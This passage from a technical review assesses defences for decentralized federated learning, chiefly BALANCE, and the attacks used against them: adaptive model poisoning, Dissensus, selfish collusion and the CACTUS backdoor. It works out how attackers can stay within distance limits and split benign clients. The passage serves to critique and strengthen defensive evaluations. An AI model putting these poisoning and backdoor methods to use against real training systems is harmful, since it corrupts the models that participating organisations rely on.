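The theorems' limit on η rules this out. By smoothness, the gradient at a model is at most L times the model's distance from any point where the gradient is zero. If such a point has length at most ψ, the distance is at most 2ψ, and no gradient is longer than 2Lψ. Since η is at most 1/(4L), ηρ is then at most 0.5ψ. At the default settings, the theorems therefore never improve on the trivial limit. A more careful proof could account for the shrinking of BALANCE's distance limit during training. With κ = 1, that limit averages 63% of its initial value, so such a proof would lower the figure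 for MNIST from 2,000 to about 1,260.

The synthetic test shows the size of the gap. Fang and colleagues use a linear regression with 100 standard normal features and true parameters of variance 25, so the true parameter vector has length about 50. With squared error as the loss, μ and L are both 2. A client that starts from zero has a gradient of length about 100 and ends with a model of length about 50, so ρ/ψ is about 2 instead of the required 1,000. The last term of Theorem 1 is then about 1,250,000, while the trivial limit is about 2,500. The term would be useful only if γ were below about 0.0006.

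BALANCE's measured error on these data was 0.36 without an attack and under all six attacks tested, so the theorem's bound is far too loose to explain the good result. An error of 0.36 is also surprisingly low, because the paper describes noise of variance 1, which should keep any model's mean squared error close to 1 or above. The data or the measurement probably differed from the description.

### Models that stay bounded under attack

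The assumption that benign models never exceed length ψ is troublesome because the attacker can affect their length. For example, a client might train a model with one parameter, w, and loss (w − 1)², starting at the best value, 1. All its neighbours are malicious, which the proof allows, and in each round they send the largest value that BALANCE accepts, which is initially 1.3 times the client's own value.

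With α = 0.5, the client's value grows by almost 15% per round, while one training step at the synthetic test's learning rate removes only 0.12% of the value's distance from 1. After ten rounds the value is about 3.9 and still growing. The theorem remains true if ψ is large enough, but a larger ψ weakens the guarantee.

Increasing local training to about 120 steps per round would make the pull back towards 1 strong enough to stop the growth eventually. Fang and colleagues' algorithm allows several local steps per round, but their proof covers only one, so the theorem doesn't cover implementers who rely on extra local training to undo the attacker's pushes.

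### Connectivity is hard to check

Connectivity still matters for learning, even though BALANCE's proofs don't use it. If malicious clients cut the network in two, neither half can reliably learn from the other's data. Connectivity also remains a common assumption. For example, *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), which studies networks whose members combine their rankings, assumes it so that honest nodes can reach consensus.

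On a ring of 20 clients with four malicious ones, the benign subgraph is connected only if the four malicious clients sit side by side, which happens in 20 of the 4,845 possible placements, or 0.4%. A client on the ring sees only its two neighbours and cannot tell whether the benign subgraph is connected. It could send a test message around the ring and wait for its return, but a malicious client can forward test messages faithfully and still send harmful models. The person who designs the graph can check more than a client can, for example that no placement of four malicious clients in the default network disconnects the others.

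Fang and colleagues measured errors of 0.10 to 0.12 for BALANCE on the ring. Under the Gaussian-noise attack, a benign client between two malicious ones would reject both and train alone, which should give it an error of about 0.29. The worst-off client had a measured error of 0.10, so the test probably had no client in that position.

Connectivity is also a weak condition. Two large groups joined by a single edge count as connected, even though one malicious client can keep them from agreeing. The guarantees for clipping therefore depend on how well connected the benign clients are.

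### What clipping guarantees

He and colleagues measure connectivity by the spectral gap of the benign subgraph, written θ here. Without attackers, one round of plain averaging multiplies the disagreement between clients by at most 1 − θ. The gap is 0 if the subgraph is disconnected and 1 if every benign client is joined to every other with equal weights. They measure the attacker's influence by δ_max, the largest total weight that any benign client gives to malicious neighbours.

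They first prove a result for a single round of clipping. If ‖·‖ is distance and the benign models start with a mean squared distance of at most D² from their average, then afterwards their mean squared distance from that old average is at most

$$\left(1-\theta+c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\right)^2D^2$$

where c is a constant that they don't specify. Averaging pulls the models together and malicious neighbours push them apart. If θ is below c√δ_max, the theorem no longer guarantees any progress.

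Their result for training requires δ_max to be at most of the order of θ². The average squared gradient then falls to roughly

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\theta^2}$$

where ζ² measures how much the benign clients' gradients differ because of their data. Unlike BALANCE's last term, this error disappears when no neighbour is malicious, and also when the data are IID. It becomes much larger in a poorly connected graph. In a test with two groups joined by one edge, adding a second edge at random raised θ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. By the formula, this cuts the remaining error by a factor of about 3.4. He and colleagues accordingly recommend adding random edges as well as clipping.

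They give θ = 0.35 and δ_max = 10% as an example of favourable conditions. The square of 0.35 is about 0.12, just above 0.10. A client with ten equally weighted neighbours, one of them malicious, would have δ_max = 0.09. With four malicious neighbours, δ_max would be 0.36, and θ would have to be about 0.6 for its square to reach that. These comparisons ignore the unspecified constants, so they can't serve as exact thresholds.

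He and colleagues' analysis also shows that collaboration speeds up training. In a fully connected network of n clients, the main term in the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ_max. Without attackers, 20 clients therefore need about a twentieth as many rounds as one client. If four of them are malicious, δ_max is 0.2 and the sum is 0.25, so the speed-up falls from about twentyfold to about fourfold.

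The theorem for training also guarantees that benign models approach one another, which BALANCE's theorems don't. A CIFAR-10 test without attackers shows why this matters. The data were IID, and a single edge joined two groups of clients. With either the trimmed mean or the geometric median, the average model within each group had over 80% accuracy, but the average model across both groups had below 30% because the groups had settled on different solutions.

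However, agreement doesn't help if clients agree on a bad model. When Fang and colleagues ran the attack designed against the trimmed mean, the models of clients using that rule ended up with a mean squared distance of only 0.01 from their average, but the highest test error of any client was 0.81.

### How many malicious neighbours any rule can tolerate

A breakdown point is the amount of malicious influence at which a guarantee fails. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) derive one for arbitrary graphs in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. They study how clients agree on an average, and require only that one use of an algorithm bring benign clients closer, on average, to the mean of their initial values.

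Their limit depends on two quantities. The first, b, is the largest total weight of malicious neighbours around any benign client. If all edges have weight 1, b is the largest number of malicious neighbours. The second is the algebraic connectivity λ₂ of the benign subgraph, which is zero if the graph is disconnected and grows as the graph becomes harder to split. In a complete graph of n benign clients with edges of weight 1, λ₂ equals n.

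An impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee progress on every graph with a given b and λ₂ if 2b is at least λ₂. In a complete graph, malicious clients must therefore make up less than a third of all clients. Adding honest neighbours doesn't by itself remove the limit, because the new edges may all lie within groups that have few links to each other.

The proposed rule, CS+, works whenever 4b is less than λ₂, so it tolerates just under a fifth of clients being malicious in a complete graph. Like the local clipping rule in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, it sets the clipping radius to the 2b-th largest distance. A version with the best possible limit, 2b instead of 4b, requires clients to know which neighbours are malicious.

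These conditions are hard to meet in a sparse graph. By a standard result in graph theory, λ₂ in a graph that isn't complete is at most the smallest number of neighbours that any node has. Suppose every client in a sparse network has ten neighbours, and some benign client has b malicious ones. That client has 10 − b benign neighbours, so λ₂ is at most 10 − b. The condition for CS+ then requires 4b to be less than 10 − b, so b can be at most 1. For the best possible rule, b can be at most 3.

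In Fang and colleagues' default test, the four malicious clients have at least 28 edges to 16 benign clients, so some benign client has two or more malicious neighbours. The guarantee for CS+ therefore does not hold for any placement of the malicious clients. If one benign client has all four as neighbours, λ₂ is at most 6 while 2b is 8, and by Gaucher and colleagues' results, λ₂ and b alone are then not enough to guarantee that any algorithm will succeed.

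The ring is even worse. If the four malicious clients sit side by side, so that the benign subgraph stays connected, λ₂ is still only about 0.04, while CS+ needs more than 4. This doesn't prove that every rule fails on the ring. Gaucher and colleagues point out that their impossibility result concerns the whole class of graphs with the same b and λ₂, and a guarantee based on other properties might cover a particular graph.

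A guarantee for one round also doesn't automatically extend to many. Repeated use of CS+ brings benign clients to agreement, but each round can add a small error to the value they agree on. For a complete graph of 20 clients with one malicious, the upper bound on the final value's squared distance from the true mean is 1.35 times the initial variance. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the clients agreeing on a value farther from the true mean than their initial values were on average.

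#### What a client has to know

CS+ needs an upper limit on b, which benign clients don't have in this threat model. Gaucher and colleagues show that using a constant clipping radius instead loses their kind of guarantee. That guarantee requires a rule's error to be proportional to the differences between a client's model and those of its honest neighbours, so the error must be zero when all the honest models are identical. With a constant radius, a malicious neighbour can still move the client by up to that radius times the neighbour's weight.

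BALANCE fails the same requirement. Suppose a client and nine honest neighbours all have the model (3, 4), and one malicious neighbour sends a model 1.5 away, just within the first-round limit. Under BALANCE, the client accepts all ten neighbours' models and moves by 0.5 × 1.5/10 = 0.075. CS+ with b = 1 would set its clipping radius to the second-largest distance, which is zero, so the client would not move.

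| | BALANCE | Clipping with the theoretical radius | CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client must know | γ, κ and the current round | Which neighbours are malicious, and how far away the benign models are | An upper limit on b |
| Condition on the graph | Connected benign subgraph, though the proofs don't use this | θ² at least of the order of δ_max | λ₂ greater than 4b |
| Data | IID | May differ between clients | May differ between clients |
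| Effect of having no malicious neighbours | The limit on harm stays the same | The error from attackers disappears | The error from attackers disappears if b is set to zero |
| Benign models approach one another | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |

Of the three methods, clients in this threat model can run only BALANCE as its theorem describes, and that theorem is the weakest. The other two require information that clients lack. A designer who can supply it still has to check the graph condition, because clients see too little of the graph to compute θ or λ₂.

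### Learning from others without trusting them

All these guarantees still allow an attacker some influence. Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that this is unavoidable, because a client that could recognise every harmful model would have nothing left to learn from others.

They divide robust rules into two families. Distance-based rules, such as BALANCE and clipping, compare a received model with a reference. Behaviour-based rules, such as UBAR's second stage, compare how well models perform on data. For each family, they set up two tasks. In the first, a client has to tell a benign update from a malicious one. In the second, it has to use only its own data to produce a model almost as good as one trained on everybody's data.

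With distance-based rules, a client that can always tell good models from bad ones can provably also find a good model without its neighbours. If it knew a reference and a distance limit that admitted all the good models and no bad ones, it could search within that limit until it found a good model.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the search may take far too long, and Raynal and Troncoso themselves call this step inefficient. Recognising a good model can be much easier than finding one among millions of parameters, so a client with a perfect filter might still save a great deal of computation by collaborating. Second, the theorem concerns a client that never makes a mistake. It shows that a client can't learn from others without risk, but not how much damage an imperfect filter must allow.

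The theorem of He et al. suggests that the damage can be small in some cases. The remaining error is proportional to ζ², so when data are IID, clients can speed up one another's training without attackers causing a lasting error. The conflict is sharpest when clients have different data. When ζ² is large, neighbours' models may reflect patterns that a client's own data don't show, so the client has little basis for judging whether an unusual model comes from an honest neighbour.

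#### The conflict in tests of clipping

Raynal and Troncoso tested clipping on MNIST with 20 fully connected users. Two were malicious and tried to drag everyone's model to all zeros over 50 epochs. The clipping radius affected honest users and attackers alike:

| Clipping radius | Learning without an attack | Progress of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None within 50 epochs | Very slow |
| 1 | Moderate | Clear, but incomplete after 50 epochs |
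| 5 | Fast | Almost complete control in just under 50 epochs |

With a radius of 1 and non-IID data, users learned nothing during the attack. With IID data they did learn, but their models still moved slowly towards the attacker's target. Raynal and Troncoso expect that the attack would eventually succeed, but 50 epochs are too few to establish this, because honest training might keep the models away from the target.

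Adapting the radius to the distances between models did not solve the problem. Malicious users could almost triple the average radius by driving the models apart, which allowed larger attacks. BALANCE's limit is harder to manipulate this way because it depends on the norm of the client's own model instead of its neighbours' distances, but an attacker who increases that norm also widens the limit.

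Two other tests used clipping in proposed applications of collaborative learning. In one, ten users, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes, and it predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Its error rate was still 32%, the same as the best result in the study that had proposed the application, because most patients in the test data didn't have the disease. In the other, 11 vehicles learned to steer. A single malicious vehicle left the error at about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study, and the honest vehicles' models steered far too little.

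These results are for clipping and two server-based rules, so they don't show how BALANCE would perform. But the theorem for distance-based rules does apply to BALANCE, and Fang and colleagues' good results against particular attacks can't refute a claim about every possible attack.

#### Clients that test models on their own data

For behaviour-based rules, Raynal and Troncoso argue that a client judges models well only to the extent that its own data resemble everyone's. A client with such data could train a good model alone. A hospital with no images of a rare disease, for instance, has the most to gain from a neighbour that has them, but it can't check whether the neighbour's model diagnoses that disease correctly.

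They measured this on MNIST with ten honest clients, one of which judged the others' updates. An update counted as harmful if it made the model worse on the full dataset, whoever had sent it. One of the rules they tried is essentially the loss test in UBAR's second stage. When the judging client had a random 10% of the training data, it accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates. When it had images of only two digits, about half of the updates it accepted were harmful. Its judgement improved sharply once it had images of eight of the ten digits, but by then it had much less to learn from the others.

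UBAR combines a distance test with a loss test. Raynal and Troncoso did not analyse such combinations, but they doubt that either test can make up for the other's weakness. They accept that the remaining risk may be tolerable in some applications, such as advertising, but not in health care. Before training, a group of hospitals would therefore need to check whether each member could detect a harmful model using test data the attacker has never influenced, and whether it could go back to a model trained on its own data if the shared model failed the test.

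## Modelling an attacker who adapts to the defence

A benign client doesn't know the attacker's strategy, so its defence has to withstand the most harmful strategy that the attacker's powers allow. Tests usually run a fixed list of attacks instead, and a defence can pass simply because none of those attacks were designed to defeat it.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *CACTUS*, tested a backdoor attack on a speech recogniser with three malicious clients out of ten. Under Krum, the backdoor's success rate was 0.46%, but it rose to 34% when the malicious clients shortened their updates to at most 1.25 times the length of an update from clean data. Under each of the eight other rules tested, the same change cut the rate to 0.7% or less. Krum would therefore have seemed safe if only the original attack had been tested, and plain averaging would have seemed safe if only the shortened version had been,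 although the original attack succeeded against plain averaging 95% of the time.

Fang and colleagues aimed Adapt, the adaptive attack in their tests, at BALANCE, and they note that it may do less harm to other aggregation rules. Its results against the median therefore don't show how the median would fare against an attacker who had studied it. A fair comparison would test each rule against an attack designed for that rule.

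An attacker can also change tactics during training. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that attackers may do this when they notice that their current tactics aren't working, and that their share of the clients may vary over time. An attacker's strategy is therefore a plan for responding to what happens during training, and a fixed formula for malicious models is a simple case of such a plan.

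A test of a few such formulas therefore gives only a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

An attacker with full knowledge of a network that uses BALANCE faces this problem:

$$\max_{\{v^t_{j\to i}\}}\; J\big(\{w_i^T : i \text{ benign}\}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v^t_{j\to i}-w_i^t\|\le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|w_i^t\|$$

The message v is the model that malicious client j sends to its benign neighbour i in round t, and w_i^t is client i's own model after local training. J measures the damage at the end of training, for example as the highest test error among benign clients, the success rate of a backdoor, or the attacker's lead in accuracy over everyone else. The attacker can send messages only along its own edges and can base them only on what it knows by round t.

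The condition on the right is BALANCE's distance limit. For another rule, the condition would be different.

The default network has 28 to 40 edges between malicious and benign clients, so an attack over 2,000 rounds consists of 56,000 to 80,000 messages. Each message is a complete model and changes how the benign clients train afterwards, so choosing the best messages is a problem far too large to solve exactly. Most published attacks simplify it by treating each round separately, fixing a direction in advance and looking for the best distance to move along it.

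How far an attacker can get also depends on what it knows:

| The attacker knows | What this allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data | Poisoning data, training a backdoor or sending noise | Label flipping, Gaussian noise, the basic version of CACTUS |
| The benign models too, or estimates of them | Hiding within the normal differences between honest models | "A little is enough" |
| The aggregation rule and its parameters too | Computing the most harmful model that the rule lets through | The attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean |
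| Everything, including the graph | Planning a separate message for each target | Dissensus, Adapt |

Attacks from the top row leave most of the available information unused, so they are mainly useful for checking that the code works.

### Four published designs

#### Attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean

Minghong Fang, the first author of the BALANCE paper, and three others had already treated attacks as optimisation problems in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020). They considered a server and asked, for each parameter, whether it would rise or fall in the coming round without an attack. If s lists these directions as +1 or −1, w is the aggregate without the attack and w′ the aggregate with it, the attacker maximises

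$$s^{\top}(w-w')$$

so it tries to move every parameter the wrong way. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the model furthest in the wrong direction that Krum will still select, and its other clients support that model by sending near copies. Against the trimmed mean, malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest ones.

Against a trimmed mean, an attacker gains nothing by sending a value far below the honest ones rather than just below them. If the honest neighbours send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values received, the result is 0.93 whether the attacker sends −59 or 0.69. The attacker can therefore avoid looking unusual without weakening the attack.

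#### The basis of Adapt

The Adapt attack comes from *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021), which generalised this approach. Malicious clients send the mean of the benign updates plus a multiple of a chosen direction, such as the reverse of the ordinary update. The attacker adjusts the multiple to move the aggregate as far as possible from where it would otherwise be. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can calculate how large the multiple may be before the rule filters the update out. Across its tests, the paper reports accuracy losses 1.5 to 60 times those from earlier attacks.

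Later researchers still use this design. In an adaptive attack from *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker runs the defender's rule on the benign and malicious updates, checks the result, and raises or lowers the attack's strength in ever smaller steps. A server has only one aggregate to attack this way, but in DFL the attacker would have to repeat the search for each benign neighbour, because each has a different model and different neighbours.

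#### A little is enough

The attacker needs to know only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter among the benign models around the target, not the rule. In He and colleagues' adaptation to graphs, malicious clients send μ − zσ, where z depends on the number of workers and how many are malicious. With 20 workers, a majority is 11, so four attackers need seven of the 16 honest workers to make up a majority. They choose z so that about seven honest values should fall below their own, which gives a z of about 0.16 if the honest values follow a normal distribution.

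A distance filter can hardly detect this attack. The length of σ equals the root-mean-square distance of the honest models from their mean, so the malicious model is only 0.16 times as far from the mean as a typical honest model. A client that rejected it would have to reject most of its honest neighbours too. This small deviation does little harm in any one round, so the attack relies on a bias that accumulates over time.

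#### Dissensus

He and colleagues designed Dissensus for decentralized networks. Server-based attacks usually have all malicious clients push one aggregate, whereas in a graph the malicious clients may not even share a neighbour. Dissensus instead tries to stop benign clients from agreeing. A malicious neighbour of client i sends

$$v_{j\to i}=w_i-\varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{benign}}W_{ik}\,(w_k-w_i)}{\sum_{l\ \text{malicious}}W_{il}}$$

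where W holds the averaging weights and ε sets the strength. For example, a client at 0 gives equal weight to eight benign neighbours, all at 1, and two malicious ones. With ε = 1, each malicious neighbour sends −4. The sum of the ten values is then 8 − 8 = 0, so the client stays where it is, as if it had no neighbours. With a larger ε it moves away from its honest neighbours. In a complete graph, the pushes on different clients cancel out, so this attack specifically measures the extra risk from a sparse graph.

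At ε = 1, plain averaging should at worst leave clients no better off than training alone, which gives an error of 0.29 in the MNIST test. Fang and colleagues measured 0.91 for plain averaging under Dissensus, so they probably used a much larger ε, though they don't report the value. A larger ε also moves the malicious models further from the client's own, so BALANCE can reject them more easily. In the example with two malicious neighbours out of ten, a message with ε = 1 would pass BALANCE's first-round limit whenever the distance between the honest neighbours' average and the client's model was within 7.5% of that model's length. Their test may not have covered an attack with such a small ε.

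### The largest push on a BALANCE client

BALANCE's distance limit caps how far a client's neighbours can move it in one round. If the client also accepts honest models, the malicious ones can cause only part of that movement. When m of the s accepted models are malicious, they contribute

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{s}\sum_{j\ \text{malicious}}(v_{j\to i}-w_i)$$

Each difference in the sum is at most γe^(−κt/T)‖w_i‖ long, so the whole push is at most

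$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{s}\,\gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|w_i\|$$

The attacker reaches this ceiling when all its accepted models lie at the edge of the limit in the same direction. With the default settings, the ceiling as a percentage of the client's model length is:

| Accepted models | First round | Halfway | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 malicious, 8 honest | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 malicious, 2 honest | 7.5% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
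| 2 malicious, none honest | 15% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

The attacker's push does not necessarily shrink as training goes on. A client with unusual data may accept models from all its neighbours at the start, then reject the honest ones as the limit tightens, while the malicious neighbours adjust their models to stay within it. The maximum push on that client would then rise from 3% in the first round to 5.5% in the last.

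These figures measure movement from the client's own model. The shift can be twice as large when measured from the model the client would have reached without the malicious models. If eight honest models lie at one edge of the limit and two malicious ones at the opposite edge, the malicious models shift the first-round result by 6% of the model's length instead of 3%, because they also reduce the honest models' influence on the result.

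### Whether Adapt comes close to this ceiling

A push of 3% matters little unless it points in the same direction every round. Suppose that the model's length stays constant, that the client always accepts two malicious and eight honest models, and that nothing undoes the pushes. Over 2,000 rounds, pushes at the ceiling would add up to about 38 times the model's length if their direction were constant, but only about 0.9 times if their directions were unrelated.

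Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out in *PoisonedFL* that in existing attacks on server-based learning, malicious clients coordinate within each round but not across rounds, so their effects partly cancel out. Adapt comes from one of the earlier attack frameworks, so it probably has this weakness too.

In real training, if the attacker targets a single client, that client's honest neighbours pull it back. If the attacker pushes every benign client in the same direction, the honest neighbours move too, and only local training counteracts the push. Suppose local training removes 10% of the deviation in each round. A steady push of 3% of the models' length per round would then hold them about 30% away from where they should be, and a push of 1.1% would hold them 11% away. If training removed only 1% per round, these distances would be ten times as large. The strength of this correction matters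 as much as γ does, but Fang and colleagues don't measure it.

Fang and colleagues also don't report enough to judge how close Adapt came to the largest change BALANCE permits. Their appendix says that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and the benign models, and the main text says that it makes small changes to benign models. They don't give the attack's objective, the distances between malicious and benign models, or the number of malicious models that clients accepted. Under Adapt, BALANCE's error on MNIST rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. Even the largest permitted change may be harmless there, or Adapt may have made much smaller changes than it could have. Fang and colleagues observe that attacks become less effective as they adapt to evade BALANCE, which fits either explanation.

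A tester can separate the two explanations by recording, for each benign client in every round, the actual malicious push as a share of the ceiling and the angle between this round's push and the previous one. A low error would be strong evidence for BALANCE if the share stayed near 1 and the angle near zero. If the share was 0.05, the low error would mostly reflect a weak attack.

### When the attacker strikes

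Fang and colleagues tested the effect of timing on the median, using the attack designed against the trimmed mean:

| Rounds under attack, out of 2,000 | Error of the worst-off client |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.38 |
| All | 0.63 |

They take this as evidence that models are harder to attack when they are close to convergence. Early damage can also last. The median's error was 0.14 without an attack, and 1,000 clean rounds after the attack in the first half didn't bring it close to that level. Even the late attack left a client worse off than if it had trained alone.

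The test doesn't show how an attack's timing affects BALANCE, whose limit is loosest in the early rounds. An attacker can send models that deviate more in those rounds, but a later attack leaves less time for recovery, and an attack in the last round leaves none. Running an attack only at constant strength throughout training doesn't properly test either case.

BALANCE also keeps no history. A client judges each message only by the two current models and the round number, so malicious neighbours can neither build up trust by behaving well nor lose it by behaving badly. A client may reject a neighbour's model in 1,999 rounds and still accept it in the last. The attacker, by contrast, can remember everything it has observed. Even without full knowledge, a malicious client receives its neighbour's new model every round and can use it to estimate whether its last message had any effect.

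### Sending different models to different neighbours

An attacker who sends separate messages to benign clients can push them apart, which can be more effective under BALANCE than pushing them all in the same direction.

Suppose the 16 benign clients in the default network form two groups of eight. Each client has seven neighbours in its own group, one in the other group and two malicious ones. All benign clients start from the same value, and local training does not change their values. The malicious neighbours send one group the highest value it will accept and the other group the lowest.

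If L is the distance limit and g the gap between the groups, then with α = 0.5 the gap after each round is

$$g_{\text{new}}=0.9\,g+0.2\,L$$

Each round, the honest edges between the groups close 10% of the gap, while the malicious messages add 0.2L. After seven rounds the gap exceeds L, assuming that L hardly changes in that time, and the two groups reject each other's models. The attacker could then stop, and the groups would stay apart unless local training happened to bring them back together, which becomes harder every round as BALANCE's limit shrinks.

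With four honest neighbours in the other group instead of one, the gap would settle at half the limit, and the groups would stay in contact. In this simple model, the groups split when each client has more malicious neighbours than it has honest neighbours in the other group.

If each malicious client had to send the same model to all its neighbours, the attacker couldn't use one client to push both groups outwards. It could still use some malicious clients to push one group and some to push the other, so requiring identical messages would weaken the attack but not rule it out.

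### Backdoors that stay within the limit

Fang and colleagues' backdoor test is easy for BALANCE to pass because the malicious clients multiply their models by 20. Even a copy of the receiving client's own model, scaled this way, would be 19 times that model's length away from it, far beyond the limit. The test therefore does not show whether BALANCE would stop a backdoor that an attacker sends unscaled.

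Recent backdoors are less conspicuous. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced semantic backdoors to federated learning, in which the trigger is a feature that can occur naturally in an input. Unlike with a pixel pattern, the attacker doesn't have to alter the input when the model is in use. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) presents SABLE, an attack on server-based learning that uses triggers such as sunglasses in a photograph. SABLE also penalises malicious updates for deviating from benign ones, which directly addresses the kind of limit that BALANCE imposes. It reached high success rates against several robust rules, including the trimmed mean.

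#### CACTUS

Feng and Stiller designed CACTUS for DFL. A natural trigger varies from one input to another (a cough may come at any point in a recording, for example), which makes it harder for a model to learn. The trigger's effect may also fade as clients repeatedly average their models. CACTUS therefore works on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before picking a label.

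The attacker prepares pairs of examples that differ only in the trigger. Both examples belong to the target class, which is the one the attacker wants the model to output, so their labels are correct. During training, the malicious client measures how the trigger changes the representation, applies the same change to the representations of ordinary examples from other classes, and trains the model to give those the target label. It also trains the model on the normal task, then sends it as the protocol prescribes. The attacker doesn't need to know the benign models or the aggregation rule.

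In the speech test, ten clients formed a complete graph, three were malicious, and the data were IID. Under plain averaging, the backdoor's success rate rose from 4% after five rounds to 31% after ten, 82% after 15 and 95% after 20. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by an average of only 0.09 percentage points across the nine rules, so ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed the attack.

The success rate averaged 51% across the nine rules, but no individual rule was near that figure. Five of them had rates above 85% and four had rates below 2%. Results for one kind of data also failed to predict those for another, as a comparison with a classifier of news-related post titles shows:

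| Rule | Success rate on speech | Success rate on titles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.4% | 78.2% |
| Median | 87.5% | 78.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.5% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 0.5% | 78.6% |
| FLTrust | 1.5% | 73.7% |

The figures for titles may overstate the attack's effect. The trigger added phrases about sources or evidence that were matched to titles from the target class, so an unattacked model might also assign some of the altered titles to that class. Feng and Stiller don't report how often this happens. Several older attacks also had high success rates on the titles, which is consistent with the added phrases causing some of the misclassifications by themselves.

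CACTUS was much weaker under less favourable conditions. On speech, its average success rate was 1.1% with one malicious client out of ten, 11% when clients had very different data, and 6% in a network of 50 clients with the same malicious share. These figures may underestimate the attack, because the runs lasted only 20 rounds and the backdoor was still growing under plain averaging.

BALANCE wasn't among the nine rules. FLTrust is the most similar of the nine, since both compare received models with the client's own, but FLTrust's results vary too widely to predict how BALANCE would perform. CACTUS failed against Krum on speech, but this doesn't show that BALANCE would stop it, because Krum uses only one of the received models, whereas BALANCE can accept them all. A malicious client that starts from nearly the same model as its neighbours and trains for one round would probably remain well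 inside BALANCE's initial limit. BALANCE still needs to be tested against CACTUS, with and without a penalty on distance.

### Selfish clients

An attacker may also want to benefit from training. Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, consider banks that train a fraud detector together. Some of the banks collude to get better models than they could train among themselves, while leaving the other banks with worse ones.

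Ruining the other banks' models would defeat this purpose, because the selfish banks want to keep learning from them. For each honest client i, the attacker therefore minimises

$$\|\hat w_i-w_i\|^2-\lambda\,\|\hat w_i-\tilde w_i\|^2$$

Here w_i is the client's model before aggregation, ŵ_i its model after aggregation, and w̃_i the model it would have had if it had aggregated only honest models. The first term keeps ŵ_i close to w_i so that the client continues to send something useful. The second rewards the attacker for moving ŵ_i away from w̃_i. A larger λ puts more weight on harm.

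With one parameter and λ = 0.5, a client at 1.0 whose honest aggregate would be 1.2 ends up at 0.8 if the attacker can reach its optimum. The attack resembles Dissensus with an ε above 1, but the selfish clients exchange their real models among themselves and send altered ones only to the others. They wait to attack until their own training loss is no longer falling quickly, because they first need good models from the honest clients. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients selfish, Jia and colleagues found that the selfish clients' models were at least 11% more accurate than the honest clients' models.

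A membership list offers no protection against these attackers, because they are genuine members with real data. The threat model has to include this goal, and evaluations must measure the selfish clients' accuracy as well as everyone else's. Evaluations must also measure the accuracy the selfish clients would reach by training only with one another, to show whether they gained from taking part.

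BALANCE's limit reduces the effect of this attack but does not prevent it. Suppose the client at 1.0 has eight honest neighbours at 1.2 and two selfish ones, which send 0.7, the lowest value it accepts in the first round. The average of the ten values is 1.1, and the client moves halfway there, to 1.05. With only the honest neighbours, it would have moved to 1.10. The two selfish neighbours therefore halve the client's move towards the honest value in that round, even though BALANCE accepts all their messages.

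## Deciding where the malicious clients sit in the graph

The damage from an attack depends on which clients are malicious and what they send. An attacker who knows the graph can look for positions that reach the most benign clients. A benign client sees only its own edges, so it can't work out how exposed it is.

A test with an arbitrary placement leaves out this advantage, so a weak defence can look strong because the malicious clients happen to reach few others. Gabrielli and Tolomei compared the placements in seven earlier papers and found no common practice. Guo and colleagues placed malicious clients at random, Jia and colleagues made the last clients in the list selfish, and Fang and colleagues fixed the malicious clients in each graph without a stated rule. In some tests, He and colleagues built a graph of honest clients and attached malicious ones to it at random. All positions are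 equivalent only in a complete graph, such as the one El-Mhamdi and colleagues use.

Random placement is a fair model of clients that fail by accident. It is a less accurate model of an attacker who chooses which clients to compromise, although such an attacker may be unable to break into the best-placed ones.

### Counting the edges around malicious clients

Fang and colleagues measure placement by the fraction of all edges that join a malicious client to a benign one. In their default network, this fraction must lie between 0.28 and 0.40. To study its effect, they generated three random graphs of 20 clients, four of them malicious, with fractions of 0.16, 0.22 and 0.32. Under the attack designed against the trimmed mean, the worst-off benign client had these test errors on MNIST:

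| Rule | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Median | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| LEARN | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

More edges to benign clients generally meant more damage, but not always. Under the attack designed against Krum, the trimmed mean's error went from 0.31 to 0.19 and then to 0.86 as these edges increased. Each fraction was also tested on a different graph, so other differences between the graphs may explain part of the pattern.

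BALANCE withstood all three placements, but none was a hard case, judging by the fraction of edges that join a malicious client to a benign one. If an attacker takes over four of 20 clients at random, the chance that any given edge joins a malicious client to a benign one is 2 × 4 × 16/(20 × 19), or 0.34. The expected fraction is therefore 0.34 on any graph, and the actual fraction was lower in all three tests.

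The fraction also includes only direct connections. On a ring of 20 clients, four malicious clients have eight edges to benign ones whenever no two malicious clients are adjacent, so the fraction is 0.40 however they are spaced. Every benign client is within two steps of a malicious one if the four are evenly spaced, but one benign client is seven steps from the nearest if they occupy every other position along one stretch of the ring.

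### Exposure over several rounds

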